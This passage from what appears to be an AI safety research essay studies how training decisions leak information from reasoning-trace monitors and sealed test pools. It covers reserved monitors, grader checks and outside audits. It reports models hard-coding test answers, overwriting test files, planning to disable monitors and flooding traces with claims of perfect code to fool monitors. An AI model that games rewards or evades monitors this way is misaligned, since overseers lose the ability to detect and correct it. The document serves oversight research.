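Under the Ladder, the team can't see that candidate 3 is worse than candidate 2. Before training candidate 4, engineers added tasks that closely resembled the open scenarios, so candidate 4 improved much more on the open scenarios than on the sealed ones. Thresholdout reveals this difference. Under the pass/fail rule, the team sees an open rate of 12% and a fail, and can't tell whether candidate 4 has overfitted.

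A pass/fail answer leaks at most 1 bit, so 20 answers leak at most 20 bits. If the process stops at the first pass, the limit falls to log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, because the first pass can come at any of 20 positions or not at all, which makes only 21 possible records.

The other rules reveal more. The Ladder's score never rises and has 21 possible values, so 20 candidates can produce about 138 billion possible records, or 37 bits. Thresholdout with a budget of three corrections can produce about 10.6 million, or 23 bits. Without any restriction, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 10,000 and carries up to 13.3 bits, so 20 answers carry up to 266 bits.

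The Generic Holdout's guarantee applies to the rule that stops at the first pass. By Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate with a true flag rate of 12% has at most about a 0.03% chance of passing, so the chance that any of 20 such candidates passes is at most 0.7%. If the team could continue until three had passed, the multiplier would rise from 20 to 8,000, and the formula would give no guarantee for a true rate of 12%. For a true rate of 13%, it would still limit the chance to about 0.01%.

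These figures measure only leakage from the sealed pool. Engineers can read all 10,000 open traces, and what they learn from them still affects how they train the next candidate.

### One alarming trace

Differential privacy protects a sealed pool by making it hard to tell whether any particular record is in it. But a safety team may need to find one particular record, because the most important of 10,000 traces could be the only one in which a model plans to disable its monitor. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2015) calls finding unusual records and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks".

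To see how severe the conflict is, suppose a program reports the number of flagged traces after adding Laplace noise of scale 1. The noise shifts the count up or down by an average of one trace.

| Traces truly flagged | Chance that the report is above 0.5 | Chance that the report is above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.9% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

An alarm set at 5 would almost always catch ten flagged traces and would rarely go off by mistake, but it would miss a single flagged trace more than 99% of the time. An alarm set at 0.5 would catch a single flagged trace 70% of the time, but it would also go off 30% of the time when there were none. If the team initially put the chance of one flagged trace at 1%, a report above 0.5 would raise that to only 2.3%. No report could raise it above 2.7%, because this much noise makes the mechanism 1-differentially private, which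 limits the change in the odds to a factor of e.

Noise of scale 1 is also far too weak to guarantee much about overfitting. The privacy argument limits the average gap between sample and population to about ε, which here is as wide as the whole range of possible flag rates. Lowering that limit to 1 percentage point requires noise of scale 100, even for one question. At that scale, even the best possible test for whether the pool contains ten flagged traces or none would be right only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

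The problem can be worse when a monitor flags traces for being unlike the others. Okada and colleagues call a record an outlier if it has fewer than k neighbours within a certain distance. Moving a single record can change whether many others count as outliers. For data with two dimensions and k = 10, it can change the number of outliers by up to 51, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change. They reduce the noise by adjusting it to the dataset. Instead of the outliers themselves, they report how many there are or which groups of attributes have many of them.

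Later work often changes the definition of privacy. *DPOAD* (2022), a method for outsourcing the search for anomalies, notes that earlier methods each relax differential privacy differently, and relaxes it too. An equivalent rule for traces might conceal ordinary ones and reveal alarming ones. People are most likely to act on the alarming traces, so the relaxed rule would leave much of the human-mediated pressure in place.

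Short answers avoid part of this conflict. A program could answer truthfully whether any sealed trace contains a plan to disable the monitor. This would leak at most 1 bit even though the answer depends on a single trace, because the bit-counting bound doesn't require each trace to have little effect on the answer. If questioning stops at the first alarm, 20 candidates again allow only 21 possible sequences of answers. After an alarm, the team would know that an alarming trace exists but not its contents.

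Someone then has to read the trace, which can contain thousands of bits, far more than the rest of the protocol leaks. The developer should therefore treat that pool of scenarios as used and seal a new one. Investigating a model that may be planning sabotage seems worth losing a pool.

### Slower repairs

Even when nothing is alarming, restricted answers slow debugging. Suppose a candidate fails because of many small problems, one of which is a hack that appears in 1 in 5,000 traces. The open pool of 10,000 traces has a 14% chance of containing no example. An engineer who could also read the sealed pool would have a 2% chance of finding none. If engineers have to work out the cause from a pass/fail answer, they may try several unnecessary repairs before finding the right one.

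Rationing questions also leaves harmful environments in use for longer. If 20 questions have to last six months, the team can ask one about every nine days. A hack that first appears just after a question, and is too rare to stand out in the open pool, can earn reward for more than a week before anyone has another chance to notice it. Meanwhile, training makes the hack more common, so the developer keeps its measurements accurate but lets its model get worse.

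Engineers under pressure to release a model will look for ways around the budget. They might write a few hundred scenarios of their own and run the same monitor on them, or ask another team for its results. Each shortcut could be reasonable by itself and might uncover a serious problem. But the record would still show 20 bits of leakage when the real number was in the thousands. The developer might then trust a guarantee that no longer applied, so it would be safer to report that leakage is uncontrolled.

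These restrictions make even less sense for monitors that protect a system in use, because a delayed or noisy answer could arrive after an agent has done the damage. The AI Security Institute points to recent incidents, including one in its own testing, in which agents did not behave as intended. A developer could let live monitors act immediately and restrict only what reaches the people who make training choices, but those people would probably hear about any serious incident anyway.

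The table compares the rules for 20 questions about a sealed pool of 10,000 traces. The possible error is the largest gap, with 95% confidence, between the flag rate measured on that pool and the true rate for one candidate that the team chooses after seeing all the answers. With no feedback, it would be 1.4 percentage points.

| Rule | Most it can leak | Possible error | Use for repair | Rare events |
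|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 266 bits | 9.7 points | Shows every change in the flag rate | Visible, even a single flag |
| Counts with noise of scale 100 | Depends on the noise | Depends on the noise | Shows large changes | Hidden, even ten flags |
| Ladder, 5-point margin | 37 bits | 3.8 points | Shows clear improvements only | Hidden, and so is any deterioration |
| Thresholdout, three rounded corrections | 23 bits | 3.2 points | Shows when the team has overfitted to the open pool | Hidden unless they appear in the open pool |
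| Pass/fail for all 20 | 20 bits | 3.0 points | Shows only whether a repair was enough | Hidden unless the question is whether any exist |
| Generic Holdout, stopping at the first pass | 4.4 bits | 1.8 points | The same, until the first pass | The same |

The possible error falls much more slowly than the leakage. Going from exact counts to a single pass cuts the leakage by a factor of 60 but the error by a factor of only about five. If a team can accept an error of 3 or 4 points, it might as well choose the rule that helps most with repairs. Of these rules, Thresholdout seems the best fit for ordinary engineering, because the team can work from the open pool and learns when that pool has become misleading. A separate yes/no alarm for the most serious behaviour would add at most 20 bits, or 4.4 if it stops the first time it goes off.

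### Blind spots survive the noise

All these rules protect a measurement of how often the monitor flags traces, but none improves the monitor. Suppose two candidates each cheat in 500 of 10,000 runs. Candidate A usually mentions the cheating in its trace, and the monitor flags all 500 runs. Candidate B rarely mentions it, and the monitor flags 50. If the program adds noise of scale 100 to both counts, the team will still see a lower count for B about 98% of the time. The team needs only one bit of information to choose B, namely which count is lower. The noise therefore hardly weakens the selection for cheating that the trace doesn't mention, even though it makes the reported counts less precise.

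More noise would weaken this selection, but only by making the monitor less useful for every choice. With enough noise, the team would pick between A and B almost at random, but it also couldn't tell either one from a candidate that never cheats.

Schulz also warns of this selection for misbehaviour that evades trace monitors. In the worked example, much of it can happen through the open pool, which engineers read to find flaws. The sealed traces come from the same models and go to the same monitor, so their flag rate will also fall, and the protocol will correctly show that the fall is not an artifact of the open sample.

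Stricter rules could limit the chance of a hidden failure. If each training plan has at most a 0.1% chance of ending in one, 21 possible records would limit the overall chance to 2.1%. This holds only if those records are all the team learns from traces, with no open pool of traces to read. A developer could run a project this way, but would lose nearly all the help that traces offer in finding flaws.

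### Use at AI companies

No AI company appears to have reported using Thresholdout, the Ladder or the Generic Holdout on reasoning traces, or adding noise to a monitor's results to protect monitorability. The closest published examples protect the privacy of chatbot users.

Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses language models to group conversations by topic and report general patterns. Researchers had applied it to more than four million conversations with Claude, according to *Urania* (2025), which describes a similar system with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method developed at Google. A language model summarises each conversation and picks a few keywords. The system counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps only those whose count exceeds a threshold. Another prompt then turns the remaining keywords into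 a list of topics.

A developer could run the same system on reasoning traces to learn which kinds of problem are common without letting anyone read the traces. That might help with widespread faults, such as models overwriting test files. But the threshold removes rare keywords because they might identify a user, so if only one trace in a million mentioned disabling a monitor, the system would almost certainly omit that mention.

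## Reserved monitors and separation between readers and trainers

Engineers who see a monitor's reports can still select for whatever it misses, even if the reports are noisy or coarse. A developer can instead limit who receives the reports. People who never learn what a monitor found can't favour models that evade it, except where it shares weaknesses with monitors they do use.

### A monitor used once

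A developer can have engineers work with one monitor during training and keep another in reserve. Nobody who makes training choices sees the reserved monitor's results until a final check before release. The reserved monitor leaks no information before that check, and the check leaks at most 1 bit if it returns only pass or fail.

How much the check reveals depends on what the reserved monitor reads. In the earlier example of a model that exploited 100 flaws, about 31 remained after three rounds of repairs, and the working monitor would have found four of them. Suppose the reserved monitor reads changes to files instead of traces, and finds half of all flaws whether or not the model mentions them. It would find about 15, including two of the working monitor's four. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate fish populations. Since the reserved monitor found two of the four flaws already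 known, it probably found about half of all the flaws, so its 15 suggest a total of about 30.

If the reserved monitor also read traces and had the same weaknesses as the working monitor, it would find about four flaws, one of them already known. The same calculation would then give a total of 16, about half the true number. Both estimates are rough because the counts are small.

The main drawback of reserving a monitor until training ends is delay. The model keeps earning reward for a hack that the monitor might have caught in the first week. A developer could instead run a few checks during training and stop at the first alarm. Three such checks and a final one have only five possible outcomes (a first alarm at any of the four, or no alarm), so they leak at most about 2.3 bits.

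### Retirement, fresh scenarios and a reading team

A developer can also retire a monitor once its findings have influenced training. The monitor can still flag problems, but the developer no longer treats the absence of flags as evidence that a model is safe. Using new scenarios in each round stops engineers from fitting a model to particular tasks, but the monitor may still miss the same kinds of misbehavior.

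A separate reading team can read every trace but pass on only agreed kinds of finding, such as "the test file in environment 112 is writable". If the team can send eight kinds of message about any of 147 environments, each message carries at most 10.2 bits, while a single trace can carry thousands.

The reading team doesn't stop silent hacks from accumulating, because it still reports the flaws that traces reveal. The main advantage of having a separate team is that engineers who never see the traces can't penalize their wording and can only repair the environment.

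| Arrangement | Leakage it stops | Leakage that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved monitor, used once | Selection based on its results | What staff know about its design, and weaknesses it shares with the working monitor | Late discovery of problems |
| Retiring monitors after use | Repeated selection against one monitor | Blind spots that the replacement shares | A steady supply of different monitors |
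| Fresh scenarios each round | Fitting to particular tasks | The monitor's blind spot | Building and labelling tasks |
| Separate reading team | The wording of traces | Which problems the team finds and reports | Slower repairs and more staff |

Staff can undermine all four arrangements by changing jobs or talking to colleagues. The effects of earlier selection can also carry over when a developer trains a new model on its predecessor's traces, even if the new model's trainers have never read any of those traces.

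Models can also learn about monitors and tests from published research. Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets, which helps others measure their models, but the tests could end up in future training data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises research in which training on descriptions of trace monitors or evaluation design led models to evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks. Anthropic (2025) reports a similar accident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had trained on the published transcripts.

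### What laboratories say they withhold

AI companies describe several partial forms of separation. Google DeepMind's July 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, reports that specialists outside the model development team try to make the model misbehave and give that team "high-level findings".

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The test ran in a secure part of Google's cloud, with cryptographic checks that each side's material stayed private. Hiding the questions prevents engineers from training on them or building tasks that resemble them. The developer can still see the scores, however, so it could still test many candidate models this way and select the ones that pass.

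Anthropic's stated position goes further, comparing its monitoring and audits to a held-out test set, although the company acts on what they find. Anthropic also avoids building near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training, and excludes public test sets by searching for "canary strings", unique text that marks a document as test material. But it discloses that it trained the new model on transcripts from earlier models, some of which had been screened by filters with access to traces. The new model therefore learned to imitate some transcripts that had passed a check of their traces.

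Anthropic has also published something close to a leakage record, in an appendix on how early alignment evaluations affected the training of Claude Opus 4. The results mainly influenced broad decisions, such as how much training to devote to harmlessness. In an exploratory effort, staff also used their automated auditing tool to make a few dozen training prompts, but saw no appreciable change in the model, even on the behaviours those prompts targeted. The appendix doesn't list individual decisions, so readers can't estimate the total leakage from it.

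Outside evaluators can withhold tests from trainers more easily than colleagues can. Apollo Research, for example, tested Opus 4 without giving Anthropic the full details of its evaluations. No laboratory appears to have reported hiding a trace monitor's results from its own training staff until a final check.

### Testing whether two monitors are independent

Two monitors that are both language models trained on similar text will probably share some errors. A reserved monitor also needs to be independent in another sense, so that acting on the working monitor's findings doesn't make the reserved one less accurate. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research, measured this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to evade one monitor and checking whether other monitors became less accurate.

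The model earned reward for writing short programs that passed a visible test, so it could cheat by hard-coding the expected answer. A monitor's suspicion score reduced the reward. The monitors included a weaker language model, Haiku 3, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-chat, each with and without access to the trace. Two other monitors were probes that scored the model's text using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so a decline in a probe's accuracy meant that the text had changed.

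The experiment distinguishes evasion from degradation. A monitor is evaded if the average suspicion score it gives hacks falls, and degraded if it gets worse at telling hacks from honest programs. The measure of degradation is d′, the difference between the average scores of hacks and honest programs, in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a random hack scores higher than a random honest program with probability Φ(d′/√2).

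The effects were uneven:

- Training against a probe substantially degraded all the language-model monitors, and training against the weak monitors degraded the probes.
- The model rarely evaded the strong monitor, and training against it made most other monitors better at detecting hacks.
- Evasion carried over between monitors more consistently than degradation did. A developer could therefore recover some of an evaded monitor's usefulness by lowering its threshold for flagging, if it has known cases with which to set the new one.

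In one run against a weak monitor, the model learned to declare hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which completely fooled the weak monitors. The strong monitor that read traces also got worse, although nobody had trained the model against it. It still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it began to rate honest programs as suspicious too. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its chance of ranking a hack above an honest program fell from 99.6% to 81%.

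These results come from one small model in one environment, and many of the estimates are uncertain. The training also applied far more direct pressure than people's decisions would. Still, the results give developers little reason to assume that a reserved monitor will stay accurate just because it was not used in training.

A developer could test this for human-mediated pressure with the two-team comparison proposed earlier, in which only one team acts on the working monitor's findings. The developer would measure how much known misbehaviour the reserved monitor detects at the start, then measure again at the end using only misbehaviour that both teams' models still commit.

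The team without those findings is needed because monitors can degrade for other reasons. In the Aether experiment, most monitors got slightly worse even when training did not penalise suspicion, probably because the model was hacking more. With 400 known cases per team, a difference of 10 percentage points in detection would be about 2.8 standard errors. A developer would also need several training runs per team, since runs can differ by chance.

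For coding tasks, hidden tests can supply the known cases. According to Schulz, a model is still hacking if its scores on the visible tests keep rising while its scores on the hidden tests fall, and if the monitor's flags disappear at the same time, the monitor has stopped detecting the hacks.

### When a reserved monitor raises an alarm

Every response to an alarm from a reserved monitor has a drawback. If the team repairs the model, the monitor no longer serves as an independent check, because the team is then selecting for a model that passes it. Discarding the model means losing a training run, and ignoring the alarm makes the monitor pointless.

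Suppose 200 of every 1,000 finished models hide a serious fault. The reserved monitor flags 60% of these and 5% of the 800 sound models, giving 120 correct alarms and 40 false ones.

- If the developer ignores alarms, 20% of released models are faulty.
- If it discards every model that raises an alarm and trains a new one from scratch, 9.5% of released models are faulty, and each release takes an average of 1.19 runs.
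- If it repairs those models, and half of the repairs to faulty ones only hide the fault from the monitor, 14% of released models are faulty. Among the repaired models alone, the figure is 37.5%.

A second reserved monitor could check the repaired models. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, about 20% of the repaired models that pass will still be faulty, the same share as among unchecked models. With these numbers, discarding is clearly safer, and the 19% more training it requires seems reasonable. As in MacDermott's argument, this depends on the replacement being close to a fresh draw.

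Developers can make some improvements without using a reserved monitor's feedback. *Monitorability Is Trainable* presents its method for making traces more informative as needing no feedback from any particular monitor. A developer could also check the data for problems before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would increase misbehaviour such as deception or flattery. Their best method ranked a harmful case above a harmless one about 80% of the time, but filtering real training data with its signals showed little advantage in open-ended conversations. For now, such forecasts can reduce the number of faulty models that reach a reserved monitor, but they can't replace the monitor's check.

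Emergencies need a rule that the developer agrees before training starts, because nobody should delay a response to protect a measurement. A workable one would be:

1. An alarm about serious harm goes at once to a small incident team, which may read any trace and can halt training or withdraw the model.
2. The incident team contains the danger first. It can usually do this without telling trainers what the monitor saw.
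3. If trainers need details to prevent harm, they get them, and the developer marks the monitor and its scenarios as spent.
4. A different reserved monitor checks the repaired model. If none is left, the developer states in its safety report that the model has had no independent check.

Once a reserved monitor has been used up, its record should give its version, the model and checkpoint that triggered the alarm, who learned what and when, and which training choices followed. The record should also list the models that the monitor can no longer be used to clear, including any later model that inherits the repaired model's weights, data or environments, all of which may carry the result of the selection.

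### Checking what graders read

Separating readers from trainers achieves little if a reward program reads the traces anyway, as happened by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI. The simplest check is to inspect what the grader received in a random sample of training episodes. Redwood Research estimates that 100 samples would probably have exposed the fault that affected 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The chance that none of the 100 would be affected is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%.

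| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

These figures hold only if the inspector recognises a trace in the grader's input and knows it shouldn't be there. Redwood Research suspects that poor communication on this point contributed to the problem. It also speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for making sure all of them kept traces from graders.

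Random sampling is inefficient for rare faults. If an error in an environment's code affects every episode there, one sample from each environment will find it, however small that environment's share of training. Redwood Research suggests extra checks near the end of training, when a small fault may have more influence.

A second check can run automatically on many episodes. A program changes the trace, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and tests whether the reward changes. Some graders score the same episode slightly differently each time, so the program should compare any change in reward with that variation.

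This test can still miss a small effect, a weakness that Redwood Research also found in OpenAI's comparison of graders. Replacing one ordinary trace with another would also miss a grader that reacts only to rare admissions. A better test would insert an explicit admission, such as a plan to deceive the user, into every altered trace.

Redwood Research estimates that one person should have been able to notice Anthropic's error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build. That is very little effort compared with a training run. But these checks detect only direct grading of the chain of thought. They would miss an engineer's response to a trace, because it will not appear in any grader's input.

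### Assessment by outsiders

To judge human-mediated pressure, outsiders would need access to a developer's decisions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that independent organisations examine a model's development as well as the finished model, and describes three kinds of assessment.

- In checkpoint evaluations, assessors test copies of the model saved during training.
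- In data inspections, they examine training examples, environments, rewards and the model's attempts.
- In process reviews, the developer shares a record of what it noticed during training and what it did in response.

The proposal is based partly on the concern that a scheming model may reveal itself midway through training and become harder to detect by the end. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a longer version of the proposal, puts the probability of this at roughly 50% or more. One reason it gives is that developers have an incentive to eliminate alarming traces, and the easiest way to do so is to train on nicer-looking ones. Apollo Research warns that repeating this often enough becomes "hard to distinguish from training directly against the CoT".

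How outside assessors get access to a model affects what the developer learns about their tests. If Apollo Research sends its tests for the developer to run, the developer can read the questions and the model's traces, so the tests are no longer reserved. If assessors run the tests themselves, they can adapt their questions, but the developer could still log the questions. The set-up that Isaac and colleagues describe might prevent this logging.

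Apollo Research expects process reviews to expose fewer commercial secrets than data inspections. Assessments can also run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows how much human-mediated optimization pressure is acceptable, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

An assessor could begin to estimate leakage from four logs:

| Log | Contents | Use |
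|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Each training choice, the options considered, the evidence that prompted it, and whether it targeted a cause or the wording of traces | Limits the information the choices can carry |
| Access | Who read which traces and monitor reports, and when | Shows which choices traces could have influenced |
| Monitors | Every use of a reserved monitor, who saw the result, and when the monitor was spent | Shows which results still count as independent |
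| Lineage | The weights, data, environments and old traces that each model inherited, including rejected checkpoints | Shows how far earlier selection can spread |

The decision log gives an upper limit on leakage. Forty yes/no decisions can carry at most 40 bits. To lower the limit, the assessor could ask a second panel to make the same decisions from outputs alone. If the panel disagrees with the team at a rate e, the outputs leave at most

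h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of uncertainty about each decision, and traces can't have supplied more than that. If the panel disagrees on four of the 40 decisions, h(0.1) is 0.47 bits and the total is at most about 19 bits. With so few decisions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 24%, which would raise the limit to 32 bits. Like other limits based on people's choices, this one works only when they choose from a short list.

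Developers would have to keep honest logs, but Apollo Research points out that they have an incentive to understate how much pressure they applied. Questions from outside reviewers can help. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which an internal team and METR saw unpublished evidence and wrote separate reviews. METR's questions exposed misunderstandings inside Anthropic about whether training put pressure on reasoning traces, and helped Anthropic change its practices sooner.

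Public disclosure is less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) checks companies' disclosures for five indicators, including how much harmful behaviour evades the monitor and how much the traces help a monitor that can already see the model's actions. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports all five, although at least one of them has reported each indicator. The paper recommends repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation.

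An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits might not cover the reasons for individual training choices, and Apollo Research does not expect regulation to require assessments of training runs in time.
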